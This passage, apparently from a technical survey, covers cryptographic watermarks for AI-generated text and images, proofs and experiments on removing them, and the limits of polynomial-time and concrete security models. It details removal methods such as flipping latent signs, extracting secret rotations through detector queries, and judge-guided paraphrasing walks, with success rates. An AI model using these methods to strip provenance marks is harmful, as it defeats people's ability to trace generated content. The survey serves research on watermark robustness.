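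The same codes can watermark images. A diffusion model turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) use a codeword to set the sign of each number. Their most robust version uses checks on only three positions. A code of 16,384 bits has about 730 billion possible checks of this kind, few enough to search, and *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) reports attacks on these codes in practice.

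Text watermarks show a similar gap between proof and practice. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents two schemes based on machines that move at random between states. One is practical and performed well on two language models. The other is provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, but is a theoretical construction.

### Surviving edits without short checks

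Even with t proportional to log n, an observer can find the checks in time n^(O(log n)), which is far less than exponential. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* that every earlier pseudorandom code had this weakness. Their own code has no short checks for an observer to find.

The construction starts from Reed–Solomon codes, in which a codeword lists the values of a low-degree polynomial at many points. A decoder can recover the polynomial even if many of the values are wrong. To hide this structure, the owner secretly shuffles the positions and relabels the possible values at each one, then adds random errors. The "permuted codes conjecture" is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the results from random strings. It applies to every linear code in which each check involves at least n^c of the n positions, for some constant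 c above 0.

This conjecture is newer and less tested than the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard, but it follows from an earlier conjecture about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers had used for private database searches. Christ, Golowich and colleagues also proved that, for codes with a fixed number of symbols, a small number of codewords (proportional to log n) look random even to an observer with unlimited time. The general conjecture is false if any of the three kinds of scrambling is left out.

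The resulting watermark survives any small enough set of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when the attacker has unlimited time and the secret key, because the decoder corrects all such errors. Only the watermark's undetectability depends on a time limit.

However, the guarantee covers few edits. If text has α bits of entropy per token, the tolerated fraction of edits is about α^7, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is one edit per 128 tokens at half a bit per token, and one per ten million at a tenth of a bit. Detection time appears to grow as λ^(O(1/α⁴)), which is polynomial for any fixed α but quickly becomes impractical as α falls. At half a bit per token, 1/α⁴ is 16, so even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, detection with λ = 128 would take about 2^112 steps.

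### Text with little entropy

Realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, according to Christ, Golowich and colleagues. This is a problem for all these schemes, because a nearly certain bit reveals little about the seed. In the toy example, if the model would write 1 with probability 0.9 at every position, the text disagrees with the seed 40% of the time, and about 4,960 of the 10,000 checks fail. Unrelated text could easily produce as many failures.

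Large vocabularies make this worse. Mazor, Morgan and Pass point out in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that the earlier robust schemes need a constant fraction of tokens to each have entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A theorem about random bit flips also gives little assurance against someone who replaces words with synonyms, because each replacement changes several bits at once.

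Their scheme chooses whole tokens and needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of them. Its watermark survives random substitutions at any rate below one half. The attacker can decide in advance what might replace each token, such as a synonym, but chance determines which tokens change. If the permuted codes conjecture holds, a version of the scheme also survives a small fraction of edits at positions the attacker chooses.

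If every token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, no watermark can withstand an attacker who may choose half of the tokens to change. Starting from any response, this attacker can reach at least half of all possible sequences. Either at least one of those sequences escapes detection, or the detector flags a random sequence with probability at least one half, which violates soundness.

### Preventing forgery and limiting who can detect

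An ordinary digital signature in the text would prevent forgery, but a single changed word would invalidate it. Lin and colleagues instead use a robust signature, which remains valid for messages close to the signed one. An attacker within the time limit still cannot produce a valid signature for a message far from all the signed ones. Lin and colleagues build the robust signature from an ordinary signature scheme and a property-preserving hash, which produces short summaries that can be compared to tell whether two texts are close.

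The watermarked model hides these signatures in the text it generates. Another version can recover part of the original response from an edited copy, so a teacher could see which passage a student had started from. The guarantees cover substitutions but not insertions or deletions.

An owner may also want to let others detect only some watermarks. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a conference whose area chairs should be able to test only submissions in their own fields. A classifier assigns each output an attribute, such as its subject, and a constrained pseudorandom function turns the attribute into a key for a pseudorandom code. Someone with a detection key can compute this function only for permitted attributes, so other watermarked outputs still look ordinary to them.

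The scheme relies on the classifier as well as on cryptography. The classifier must almost always assign the same attribute to two outputs for the same prompt, and a polynomial-time attacker must have only a negligible chance of changing that attribute with a small edit. The second requirement is close to the computational robustness that Garg and colleagues defined, which nobody appears to have proved for a classifier of ordinary text.

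| Scheme | Changes the guarantee covers | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | Cropping to an unbroken excerpt with enough entropy | One-way functions exist |
| Christ and Gunn | Random substitutions at any fixed rate below 1/2, and random deletions at any fixed rate below 1 if the text is varied enough | Parity with noise is hard for time 2^(O(√g)) with a g-bit secret, or both it and planted XOR are hard for polynomial time |
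| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Any edits to a fraction of about α^7 | A variant of the permuted codes conjecture |
| Mazor and colleagues, random changes | Random substitutions at any fixed rate below 1/2 | The stronger form of parity with noise |
| Mazor and colleagues, chosen edits | Any edits to a fraction of about δ⁴, if a fraction δ of tokens have one bit of entropy | The permuted codes conjecture |
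| Lin and colleagues | Substitutions within a set distance | Secure signatures, property-preserving hashes and a robust way to hide messages in text |
| Huang and colleagues | Substitutions in a small constant fraction of the output | The stronger form of parity with noise, a constrained pseudorandom function (from learning with errors or the Diffie–Hellman problem), and a robust classifier |

### Images and attackers who can query the detector

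An undetectable watermark can still be easy to remove. In the image scheme of Gunn, Zhao and Song, the detector uses only the signs of the 16,384 starting numbers, and an attacker can flip the signs of those closest to zero. The numbers follow a bell curve and together form a vector of length about 128. Flipping the signs of the 10% nearest to zero takes a change of length about 3, whereas random noise would need a length of about 42 to flip as many.

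An earlier defence rotated the list with a secret matrix before generating the image, so that attackers would not know which direction to push. Its security proof covers attackers who only see watermarked images. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) shows that attackers who can also query the detector can recover the matrix. Since the matrix never changes, they can then remove the watermark from every later image. Such access is realistic because Google already lets the public query the detector for its SynthID watermark.

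Lee and Chang use a new secret transformation for each image. The transformation is determined by a random number, which is hidden in the image under a long-term key. The detector uses the key to recover the number. Using standard cryptographic tools, they prove that no polynomial-time attacker has a noticeably better chance of removing the watermark than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large as the attacker's change. To do as well as random noise of length 42, such an attacker would therefore need a change of length at least about 30, instead of 3.

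The factor √2 is the best possible for their scheme. The proof applies to attackers who submit all their queries in one batch, before they receive the image they want to clean, so they cannot adapt a query to earlier answers or test a partly cleaned image. Lee and Chang argue that batches are the more realistic threat because attackers can spread them over many accounts to get around query limits, while adaptive queries must be made one after another.

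## Whether an efficient attacker can always remove a watermark

Every robustness guarantee in the last section limits how much of the content an attacker may change. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) removes that limit and proves that an attacker can remove any watermark from a model's outputs under two conditions. The attacker must be able to judge the quality of a response and make small changes that often preserve it, and such changes must lead fairly quickly from any good response to any other. The attacker may have much less computing power than the owner's model, and doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme, so hiding the key better doesn't prevent the attack.

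### Strong watermarks and the attacker's tools

A student who wants to hand in a model's essay without being detected can use any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade, whether or not it paraphrases the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure quality with a function Q(x, y), which grades response y to prompt x between 0 and 1. A watermark is strong if no attacker with limited computing time can turn a marked response into an unmarked one without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to 10% of the words. All the schemes in the last section are weak by this definition.

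The proof gives the attacker two "oracles", the usual term in complexity theory for a subroutine whose inner workings the proof ignores:

- The quality oracle returns Q(x, y) for any response.
- The perturbation oracle makes a random change to a response. With probability at least ε_pert, the new version is at least as good as the old one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that real attackers have rough versions of both. An attacker can ask the watermarked model to grade responses and use a much smaller model to suggest changes. An attacker with an unmarked model as good as the owner's could use that model instead, so the theorem matters only when the attacker's own tools are weaker.

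### The random walk

The attacker starts from the marked response, proposes a random change, keeps it if the new response's grade is no lower than the original's, and repeats. This is a random walk on the set of good responses.

Suppose a text has 100 places where either of two words would do equally well, which makes 2^100 equally good texts. At each step, the attacker picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose its word. After 1,000 steps, the chance that any place has been missed is below 0.5%, so the result is an almost uniformly random choice among the 2^100 texts, regardless of the words in the watermarked original. If only one proposed change in three preserved quality, the attacker would need about 3,000 proposals to complete those steps.

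The number of steps a walk takes to forget its starting point is its mixing time. Let t be the longest mixing time for any prompt and any quality threshold the theorem covers, and let ε_pos be the false-positive rate, the chance that a detector with a random key flags a given text. The theorem requires that the walk can get from any good response to any other without dropping below the threshold, and that it does not return to its starting point only at fixed intervals. The attacker then succeeds with probability about

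(1 − ε_pos)/2,

using at most a constant times t/ε_pert proposals. The factor of 1/2 appears because this version assumes good mixing only above the median quality of the model's responses. If mixing is good at nearly all quality levels, the probability approaches 1 − ε_pos. With a false-positive rate of 10%, these figures are 45% and 90%.

The proof relies on the owner choosing the key independently of the attacker's walk. Once the walk has mixed, its current text carries no information about the key, so the detector flags it no more often than it would flag unrelated text. This argument has a small gap, because the threshold is the grade of the marked response, which may depend on the key. A coarse grading scale fixes this, since with ten possible grades the chance of a flag is at most ten times the false-positive rate.

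The conditions guarantee that the walk mixes eventually, but it might take exponentially long. A standard bound on the mixing time is, up to a constant,

(1/(1 − g)) · ln(1/(π_min·ε_dist)),

where g measures how slowly the walk forgets its start, π_min is the long-run probability of the rarest text, and ε_dist is the permitted distance from perfect mixing. Even with 2^500 equally likely texts and ε_dist at 1%, the logarithm is only about 351. The attack's running time therefore depends mainly on g, which is close to 1 when the set of good responses has a bottleneck.

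Suppose the watermark influences the name of a story's hero, which appears 20 times. Changing one mention makes the story inconsistent, so the judge rejects the change. A walk that alters one word at a time therefore hits a bottleneck and never reaches a new name, but a perturbation that replaced all 20 mentions at once would.

### Why robustness proofs still hold

The theorem is consistent with the robustness proofs for pseudorandom codes, because those proofs cover only content close to the original. Once the attacker's random walk has mixed, the resulting text need not resemble the original any more than a fresh response would.

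This difference can be large for images. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the secret rotation described in the last section. With this rotation, an attacker who has only seen watermarked images does no better than someone who adds random noise of the same length as the attacker's change. The guarantee covers limited changes, such as the noise of length 42 in the earlier example. But two independent sets of starting numbers are about 181 apart, and the pictures they produce from the same prompt may be equally good.

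Some schemes are designed so that the watermark no longer counts once a text is far enough from the model's responses. Lin and colleagues divide a text into blocks, and their detector accepts it only if all blocks except perhaps the last are close to consecutive blocks of a response the model gave. If an efficient attacker reaches a good text far from every such response, the detector will almost certainly reject it, since otherwise the attacker would have forged a watermark. The walk therefore only has to get far enough away, and doesn't have to mix. So a watermark that is unforgeable in this sense cannot be strong wherever an efficient attacker can reach such a text.

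*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), written in part by three of Zhang's co-authors, gives a more precise limit for attackers who change each symbol of a codeword independently. Replacing every bit with a random one changes about half the bits and removes all information about the original, so a sound detector cannot flag the result. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols, or 75% when there are four. It applies however little computing time the attacker has, and the attacker needs no oracles. Francati and colleagues also built codes that withstand any lower rate of independent changes.

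They then tested the image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song. An ordinary crop and resize flipped about half of the signs and consistently stopped the decoder from finding the watermark, with no obvious damage to the picture. The attacker needed neither a judge nor a long walk, whereas removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive rewriting.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, conclude that the theorem rules out one very strong guarantee but leaves many deployed watermarks useful. Since August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required new systems to mark their outputs, but the marks need to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so the law doesn't require that guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping generated text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

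### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack in 2023 on three text watermarks and two image watermarks. Of the text watermarks, KGW makes a model favour words from a secret list that changes with the preceding words, Unigram uses a single fixed list, and EXP marks text without changing its average distribution. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters generated the text by continuing news articles. In the table, a p-value is the probability that unmarked content would look at least as marked as the tested content. GPT-4 compared each result with the original on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the altered version).

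| Watermark | Average p-value before | Average p-value after | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW (text) | 0.002 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Unigram (text) | 0.00000000005 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| EXP (text) | Below 0.0002 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature (images) | 0.000006 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark (images) | 0.00002 | 0.21 | −0.14 |

All five averages were above 0.05, a common cut-off for detection, and GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues had the model that proposed the text changes write 40 such articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time. The weak model therefore did much better when paired with a judge than it did alone.

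The figures for text are averages over successful attacks, so they don't give a success rate. Some runs also stopped as soon as the detector's score was low enough, but the attacker in the theorem doesn't have that score. No people judged the results. In the talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Boaz Barak, one of Zhang's co-authors, called the experiments a proof of concept and said the implementation was not perfect.

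### Later tests with stricter judges

The main rebuttal is *Sandcastles in the Storm*, by Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025). They attacked KGW and two watermarks that take meaning into account, SIR and Adaptive, on text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried seven kinds of edit, ranging in scale from single words to whole documents.

To test for mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, altered one in 100 to 1,000 steps, and asked a language model which of the two the altered text had come from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. One model answered 98.8% of 4,555 questions correctly, and stronger models got the rest right.

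This shows that the walks had not mixed, but a watermark can disappear long before they do. In many schemes, the evidence at each word depends on that word and the h words before it. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if an editor replaces a fraction δ of the words at random, a share (1 − δ)^(h+1) of the average signal survives. With h = 4 and 30% of the words replaced, 17% of the signal survives, and a detector would need about 35 times as much text for the same confidence. Yet 70% of the words are still in place, so anyone could tell where the text came from. Consistent with this, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that sentence-level changes removed the SIR watermark from 75% of texts, although every text remained traceable.

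Their findings on quality are harder to rebut. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time. Ten volunteers compared samples of the successful results with the originals and judged about 60% of the results worse, which lowers the estimated success rate to 10.5%.

These averages include kinds of change that hardly ever work, which a sensible attacker would avoid. With the best kind of change for each watermark, the success rates after human review are 23% for KGW, 49% for SIR and 18% for Adaptive. These rates are rough because the volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination. An attacker who reads the results can also try again after a failure.

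In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five attacks on six text watermarks. One was a step-by-step search guided by a quality score, much like the random walk. Against KGW on three models, it removed the watermark from 61% to 81% of detected texts, but only 26% to 39% of all texts both lost the watermark and passed an automatic quality check. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole text removed the watermark from 67% to 88% of detected texts, and 57% to 78% of all texts both lost it and passed the check. Slow mixing therefore does little to protect a watermark, because an attacker can use a different method.

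The quality check tested only whether the result was good enough, whereas Zhang and colleagues require it to be as good as the original. The watermarked models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the rewriting model was at least as capable as they were, it could have written an unmarked text from scratch.

### Whether judging is cheaper than writing

For text, much of the disagreement is about the quality oracle. Barak argues that a model that can write a good essay can also grade one, so the student can use the watermarked model itself as the oracle. Many tasks support this. Running a program on a set of tests is usually easier than writing it, and a computer can check a formal proof quickly even if finding it took years. The attacker also starts with a good response, and comparing two texts may be easier than grading one on its own. Zhang and colleagues expect the advantage to shift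 further towards attackers as models improve.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. A user asks for a good essay that also satisfies an arbitrary numerical condition, chosen so that only one good essay is likely to meet it. A model that complies has no freedom left to add a watermark. But there may be no faster way to comply than trial and error, and finding the one suitable text among 2^100 that way takes about 2^100 attempts. This particular attack might therefore remain impractical however capable models become.

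Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that language models judge as well as they write. Models learn to produce plausible text, mostly from polished examples, and rarely see the drafts and criticisms from which people learn to judge. To test this, the researchers collected human verdicts on 795 altered texts. The best automatic judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77.4%. About a quarter of the texts it approved were worse than the originals. This judge was too expensive for long attacks, so the attacks used a cheaper one that scored 69.8%. Models have improved greatly since, and a judge built in late 2026 might do considerably better.

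Even a small error rate in the judge can cause a long walk to end at a spoiled text. Suppose the walk can reach 1,000 spoiled texts for every good one, and the judge accepts every good text and 1% of the spoiled ones. Then ten of every eleven accepted texts are spoiled, and a walk that visits all accepted texts equally often will probably end at a spoiled one. Zhang and colleagues assume an exact judge for simplicity and acknowledge that a real one would allow some loss of quality. Better proposals would reduce the problem, because fewer of the texts the walk reached would be spoiled.

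For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing one. In two artificial tasks described earlier, the encrypted circle and Gluch and Goldwasser's generative task, a model can produce correct answers without being able to tell whether a given answer is correct. Ordinary writing may have a milder form of this problem. A small change to a news report can make it false but no less fluent, and a judge who doesn't know the facts would approve it. The model's owner avoids this problem because adding an undetectable watermark doesn't require grading the result.

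An attacker also needs more than a fast way to check quality. Suppose a model issues vouchers, each with a serial number and a digital signature that anyone can check. The owner hides a watermark in each serial number by making its second half a pseudorandom function of the first. The attacker can check perfectly whether a voucher is valid, but without the signing key cannot make a new valid one, even by altering an existing one. Every valid voucher the attacker can present therefore still has its watermark, so this invented task has a strong watermark. Essays and photographs are different, since anyone can alter them slightly without making them worthless.

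An experiment could settle the question for a particular kind of text. The attacker's judge and editor would both have to use much less computation than the watermarked model, and the attacker would get no help from the detector. Experts who didn't know which version was which would then compare the edited texts with the originals. If the attack removed the watermark without lowering quality, Zhang and colleagues would be right about that kind of text. If quality fell with every judge that used less computation than the model, the watermark would be strong in practice against such attackers. The answer could well differ between program code, which can be checked with tests, and news reports, which can't be judged without knowing the facts. For images, the experiment should include detectors that try to undo cropping and resizing. Otherwise those edits alone could defeat the watermark, and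 the experiment wouldn't test the attacker's ability to judge quality.

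## Whether polynomial time is a fair model of real computing power

Many theorems about robustness, backdoors and watermarks allow an attacker any polynomial running time but no more. This convention dates from the 1960s. It suits cryptographers, who can lengthen their keys when computers get faster, but it fits a trained model of fixed size less well.

### The case for polynomial time

Edmonds, in *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* (1965), gave a fast algorithm for pairing up as many points of a network as possible when only linked points can be paired. The obvious method is to try every set of links, but a network with 100 points and 200 links has 2^200 sets, or about 10^60. Edmonds's algorithm takes on the order of n^4 steps for n points, which is 100 million for this network. He called an algorithm "good" if its number of steps grows only like a fixed power of the problem's size. He argued that,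 in practice, the difference between such growth and exponential growth often matters more than whether a problem has a finite algorithm at all.

Whether an algorithm takes polynomial time hardly depends on the machine. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) found in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* that some obvious changes to their model of a computer left their classes of problems unchanged. Other changes affect running times, but usually only by a polynomial factor. For example, a machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs about n. Quantum computers may be an exception, since they can factor large numbers in polynomial time, which ordinary computers probably cannot do.

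Cobham defined the same class without referring to a machine. As Bellantoni and Cook recount in *A New Recursion-Theoretic Characterization of the Polytime Functions* (1992), he started with a few simple functions and built new ones in two ways: by feeding the output of one into another, and by a limited form of repetition. The resulting functions are exactly those a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

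Security proofs depend on polynomial-time programs staying polynomial when they are combined. Suppose a program takes n² steps and calls a subroutine that takes n³ steps on inputs of length n. The program can make at most n² calls, on inputs of length at most n², so the total is at most about n² × (n²)³ = n^8 steps, which is still polynomial. A proof can therefore turn an attacker into an algorithm for a hard problem without tracking how often the algorithm runs the attacker. But the exponent grows. At n = 1,000, the two programs take a million and a billion steps separately, while the bound for the combination is 10^24.

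The last argument is that honest users can offset faster attackers by raising the security parameter, such as the length of a key. In the 1950s the mathematician John Nash observed that a long enough key makes it impractical to try every key. LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a Computationally Infeasible Attack* quotes him and compares the security parameter to a knob. If attackers' computers become 1,000 times faster, ten more bits of key restore the old level of security against trying every key. If honest users' work grows as the cube of the key length, going from 128 to 138 bits increases that work by only 25%.

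### Growth rates at a fixed size

Suppose there are two ways to break a system with an n-bit key. One takes n^12 steps and the other takes 2^(n/8). For a 256-bit key, the polynomial attack takes 2^96 steps, so a computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 2.5 trillion years. The exponential attack takes 2^32 steps, or about four seconds on the same computer. The polynomial attack becomes faster only when keys exceed about 950 bits, and at that length both attacks take about 2^119 steps.

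Defenders of the convention reply that such exponents are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, researchers have found algorithms with reasonable constants and exponents, such as a constant below 1,000 and an exponent below 7, for nearly every problem known to be solvable in polynomial time. Even within those limits, an algorithm that takes 999·n^6 steps needs about 10^21 steps at n = 1,000. The reply also concerns problems that people have worked hard to solve quickly. The exponents in a security proof may come from combining several programs, and perhaps nobody has tried to reduce them. Christ, Golowich and colleagues' watermark detector, for instance, runs in polynomial time but could need 2^112 steps on ordinary text.

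Edmonds knew his criterion was rough, because in practice people only consider problems up to a certain size. He also warned that applying it rigidly would hold back useful algorithms. His example was the simplex method for linear programming, whose worst-case running time was then unknown. Klee and Minty later found inputs on which it takes exponential time, but it usually runs fast and people still use it.

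Definitions that apply only when n is large enough also guarantee nothing at any particular n. Garg and colleagues call a classifier computationally robust if efficient attackers gain only a negligible advantage. A function that equals 1 for every n up to a million, and 2^(−n) after that, is negligible, so a classifier could meet the definition and still fail completely at every size anyone uses.

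A cryptographer can allow for this by choosing a longer key, and so can the owner of a watermark, whose key is separate from the model. The owner of an image classifier has no comparable parameter. Using larger images would change the task without necessarily making attacks harder to find. In the untrained networks that Daniely and Mehalel studied, attacks on larger images need smaller changes relative to the image's length.

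### Concrete security

A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker with running time at most t succeeds with probability (or advantage) above ε. Cryptographers often add a limit q on the number of queries. Because these claims use actual numbers, they can apply to a single key length or a single model. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, describe how cryptographers usually argue for such claims. They prove that a complicated scheme is nearly as secure as one of its components, then estimate the component's security from the best attacks that years of effort have produced.

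One example is CBC-MAC, which uses a secret key to compute a short tag for a message, so that someone else with the key can check whether anyone has altered it. It can use the standard cipher AES, which works on blocks of 128 bits. For an attacker who sees tags on q messages of m blocks each, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway proved that

advantage against CBC-MAC ≤ advantage against AES + (qm)²/2^127,

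where the attacker on AES may take slightly longer. If the messages contain 2^50 blocks in total, the last term is 2^(−27), or about one in 134 million. If attackers' advantage against AES is at most 2^(−21), their advantage against CBC-MAC is below one in a million. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, the last term becomes (qm)²/2^63. It exceeds 1 before the messages reach 2^32 blocks, about 34 gigabytes, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

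Other losses multiply the attacker's time. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, define the tightness gap of a proof. Suppose the proof turns an attack that takes time T and succeeds with probability ε into an algorithm that solves a hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The gap is

T′ε/(Tε′).

The original proof for full domain hash, a simple signature scheme, has a gap of about the number of times the forger computes the hash function. If the hard problem takes 2^128 steps and the forger computes 2^60 hashes, the proof guarantees only that forgery takes about 2^68 steps. A later proof for the RSA version of the scheme replaces the number of hashes with the number of signatures the forger has seen. With 2^30 signatures, the guarantee rises to 2^98 steps, although the two proofs establish the same thing in terms of polynomial time.

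Putting numbers into a proof can show that it guarantees nothing. One asymptotic theorem covers the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used for their robust-learning task. Some people took the theorem to mean that a generator with a 768-bit modulus could safely output nine bits per step. Koblitz and Menezes checked the best concrete versions, and one of them guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number. (The learning task takes only one bit per step.)

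They also report a calculation for learning with errors, the assumption behind much of the encryption in the earlier sections. A theorem shows that anyone who can solve typical instances can also solve the hardest instances of a certain lattice problem. For one reasonable choice of parameters, an algorithm that solves typical instances in time T would yield a quantum algorithm that solves the lattice problem in time 2^504·T. This is so slow that the theorem gives no assurance at this size, so confidence in the assumption has to come from failed attempts to break it.

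Some proofs in learning theory carry a hardness assumption over to learning with almost no loss. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues' distinguisher makes training examples, trains the learner once and runs the resulting classifier once. Suppose no algorithm can gain an advantage of 0.1 against their generator in 2^80 steps at some key length. Then no learner can reach 60% robust accuracy on their learning task if these three stages together take fewer than 2^80 steps.

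### Merkle's puzzles and quadratic gaps

Exact budgets also let us study schemes that a polynomial-time attacker can break. Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, describe fine-grained cryptography as security against attackers who run in time N^c, where N is the honest parties' running time and c is a constant above 1. The hope, as *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) explains, is that although problems solvable in polynomial time are easier than NP-hard ones, a large enough exponent might still give honest parties a sufficient advantage.

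The first such scheme was a way for two people who share no secret to agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything. Merkle (1978), in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, proposed the following steps:

1. The sender makes N puzzles. Each is an encrypted message that contains an identification number, a secret key and a constant that everyone knows.
2. The sender encrypts each puzzle with a weak key, one of only about N possibilities, and sends all the puzzles to the receiver.
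3. The receiver picks one puzzle at random and tries the weak keys until the constant appears. This takes about N steps.
4. The receiver announces the identification number from the puzzle. The sender looks up the secret key that goes with it, and both now have the same key.

The eavesdropper hears the identification number but can't tell which puzzle it came from. To find the right one, she has to solve half of the puzzles on average, which takes about N²/2 steps.

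Whether this protects anyone depends on N. Suppose each honest party has a machine that can try a billion keys a second, and the eavesdropper has 10,000 such machines. The table assumes each puzzle takes 32 bytes.

| N | Receiver's time | Eavesdropper's average time | Data to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.001 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 32 megabytes |
| One billion | 1 second | 14 hours | 32 gigabytes |
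| One trillion | 17 minutes | 1,600 years | 32 terabytes |

An eavesdropper with k times the receiver's computing speed needs N/(2k) times as long as the receiver. A 10,000-fold advantage in hardware is therefore decisive when N is a million, but not when N is a trillion. The amount of data the parties must exchange is a greater obstacle. Merkle acknowledged that realistic security would need a large and costly N, and he hoped that someone would find a method with an exponential gap. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) shows that some broad types of protocol cannot avoid this heavy communication. If the honest parties make ℓ queries to a shared random function and want security against about ℓ² queries, they must exchange at least on the order of ℓ bits.

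Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, proved that no key agreement protocol that relies only on a random function can achieve more than a quadratic gap between the honest parties' queries and an attacker's. The best attack known before theirs needed about n^6 queries against honest parties who make n. If a gap that large had been possible, honest parties could have spent 10^9 operations and forced an attacker to spend 10^54. They also repeat Merkle's argument that faster computers favour the honest parties. If everyone's machines become 1,000 times faster, the honest parties can use 1,000 times as many puzzles in the same time. The eavesdropper then has a million times as much work and needs 1,000 times as long. Quantum computers would remove this advantage from Merkle's protocol, because quantum search breaks it with about n queries, but other protocols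 would keep a gap of nearly n^1.5.

Smaller gaps offer much less protection. Couteau and colleagues study a function that multiplies an n-by-n matrix by a vector and outputs the matrix and the product. Computing it takes about n² operations. Inverting it means solving a system of linear equations, which takes about as long as multiplying two matrices. If that takes n^2.372 operations, ignoring constants, then at n = one million the attacker does about 170 times as much work as the honest party. Couteau and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by OpenAI that gives an exponent of 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers, and a later preprint that extends it to every field. With that exponent, the factor would be about 32. An attacker with thousands of times the honest party's computing power could easily do the extra work in either case. Couteau and colleagues see a benefit in such problems, because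 a break would at least provide a faster way to solve linear systems.

In the three-way theorem of Głuch and colleagues, the defender needs slightly more than the square of the attacker's budget. A quadratic gap can also depend on how one measures computation. Bernstein and Lange note that some algorithms that take T steps on a machine with fast access to memory need more than T² gates when written as circuits.

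### Attackers with free advice

An attacker modelled as a family of circuits can use a different circuit for each input length. The usual definitions measure the size of these circuits but not the work needed to find them. A circuit can therefore contain any fact that would help the attack, even one that nobody could discover. Theorists call these built-in facts advice and call attackers that can use them non-uniform.

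If a company publishes a classifier that has at least one adversarial example, some small circuit has that example built in and outputs it immediately, however hard it is to find. So we can't truthfully claim that no small circuit outputs an adversarial example for that classifier. Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which turn long inputs into short outputs. Some two inputs must share an output, so a short program that prints such a pair exists even if nobody ever finds it. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the attacker's circuit before the challenger trains the classifier and draws the input. Their guarantee is therefore an average over possible classifiers and inputs, and need not hold for the particular classifier a company publishes.

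Advice can also help against randomly chosen keys. P-256 is a standard elliptic curve, a set of about 2^256 points on which many systems base their keys. These systems all use the same curve, so an attacker can prepare in advance. On a smaller curve with a million points, for example, the attacker could fix a rule that leads from each point to another. The attacker then follows 100 walks of about 100 steps, starting from points whose secret keys are known, and stores where each walk ends. These walks cover about 10,000 points, or 1% of the total.

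To attack a new key, the attacker starts a walk from the corresponding point. Each step has a 1% chance of reaching a covered point. From there the new walk follows the old one to its stored end, which reveals the key. The walk has a 63% chance of reaching a covered point within 100 steps. The standard method without preparation takes about 1,000 steps.

On P-256, Bernstein and Lange's version of this attack takes about 2^86 steps, compared with about 2^128 for the standard attack. But preparing it takes about 2^170 steps, over four trillion times as many as the standard attack takes. The usual definition of concrete security does not count the preparation, so by that definition P-256 is much weaker than anyone had claimed. Bernstein and Lange found similar attacks on AES and RSA. They stress that users have nothing to worry about and that the problem is with the definition.

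Cryptographers disagree about whether this is a serious fault. In lecture notes, Bellare and Goldwasser argue that a proof against non-uniform attackers is better because it covers more attackers. Bellare also told Koblitz that concrete security is non-uniform by nature. Preparation can help real attackers, too. MIT's *Non Uniform Computation*, a course handout, notes that attackers have broken Diffie–Hellman key exchange by doing most of the work in advance, when many users shared the same prime number. A model that many organisations run could be a similar target because an attacker could study one copy at length and use the results against all of them.

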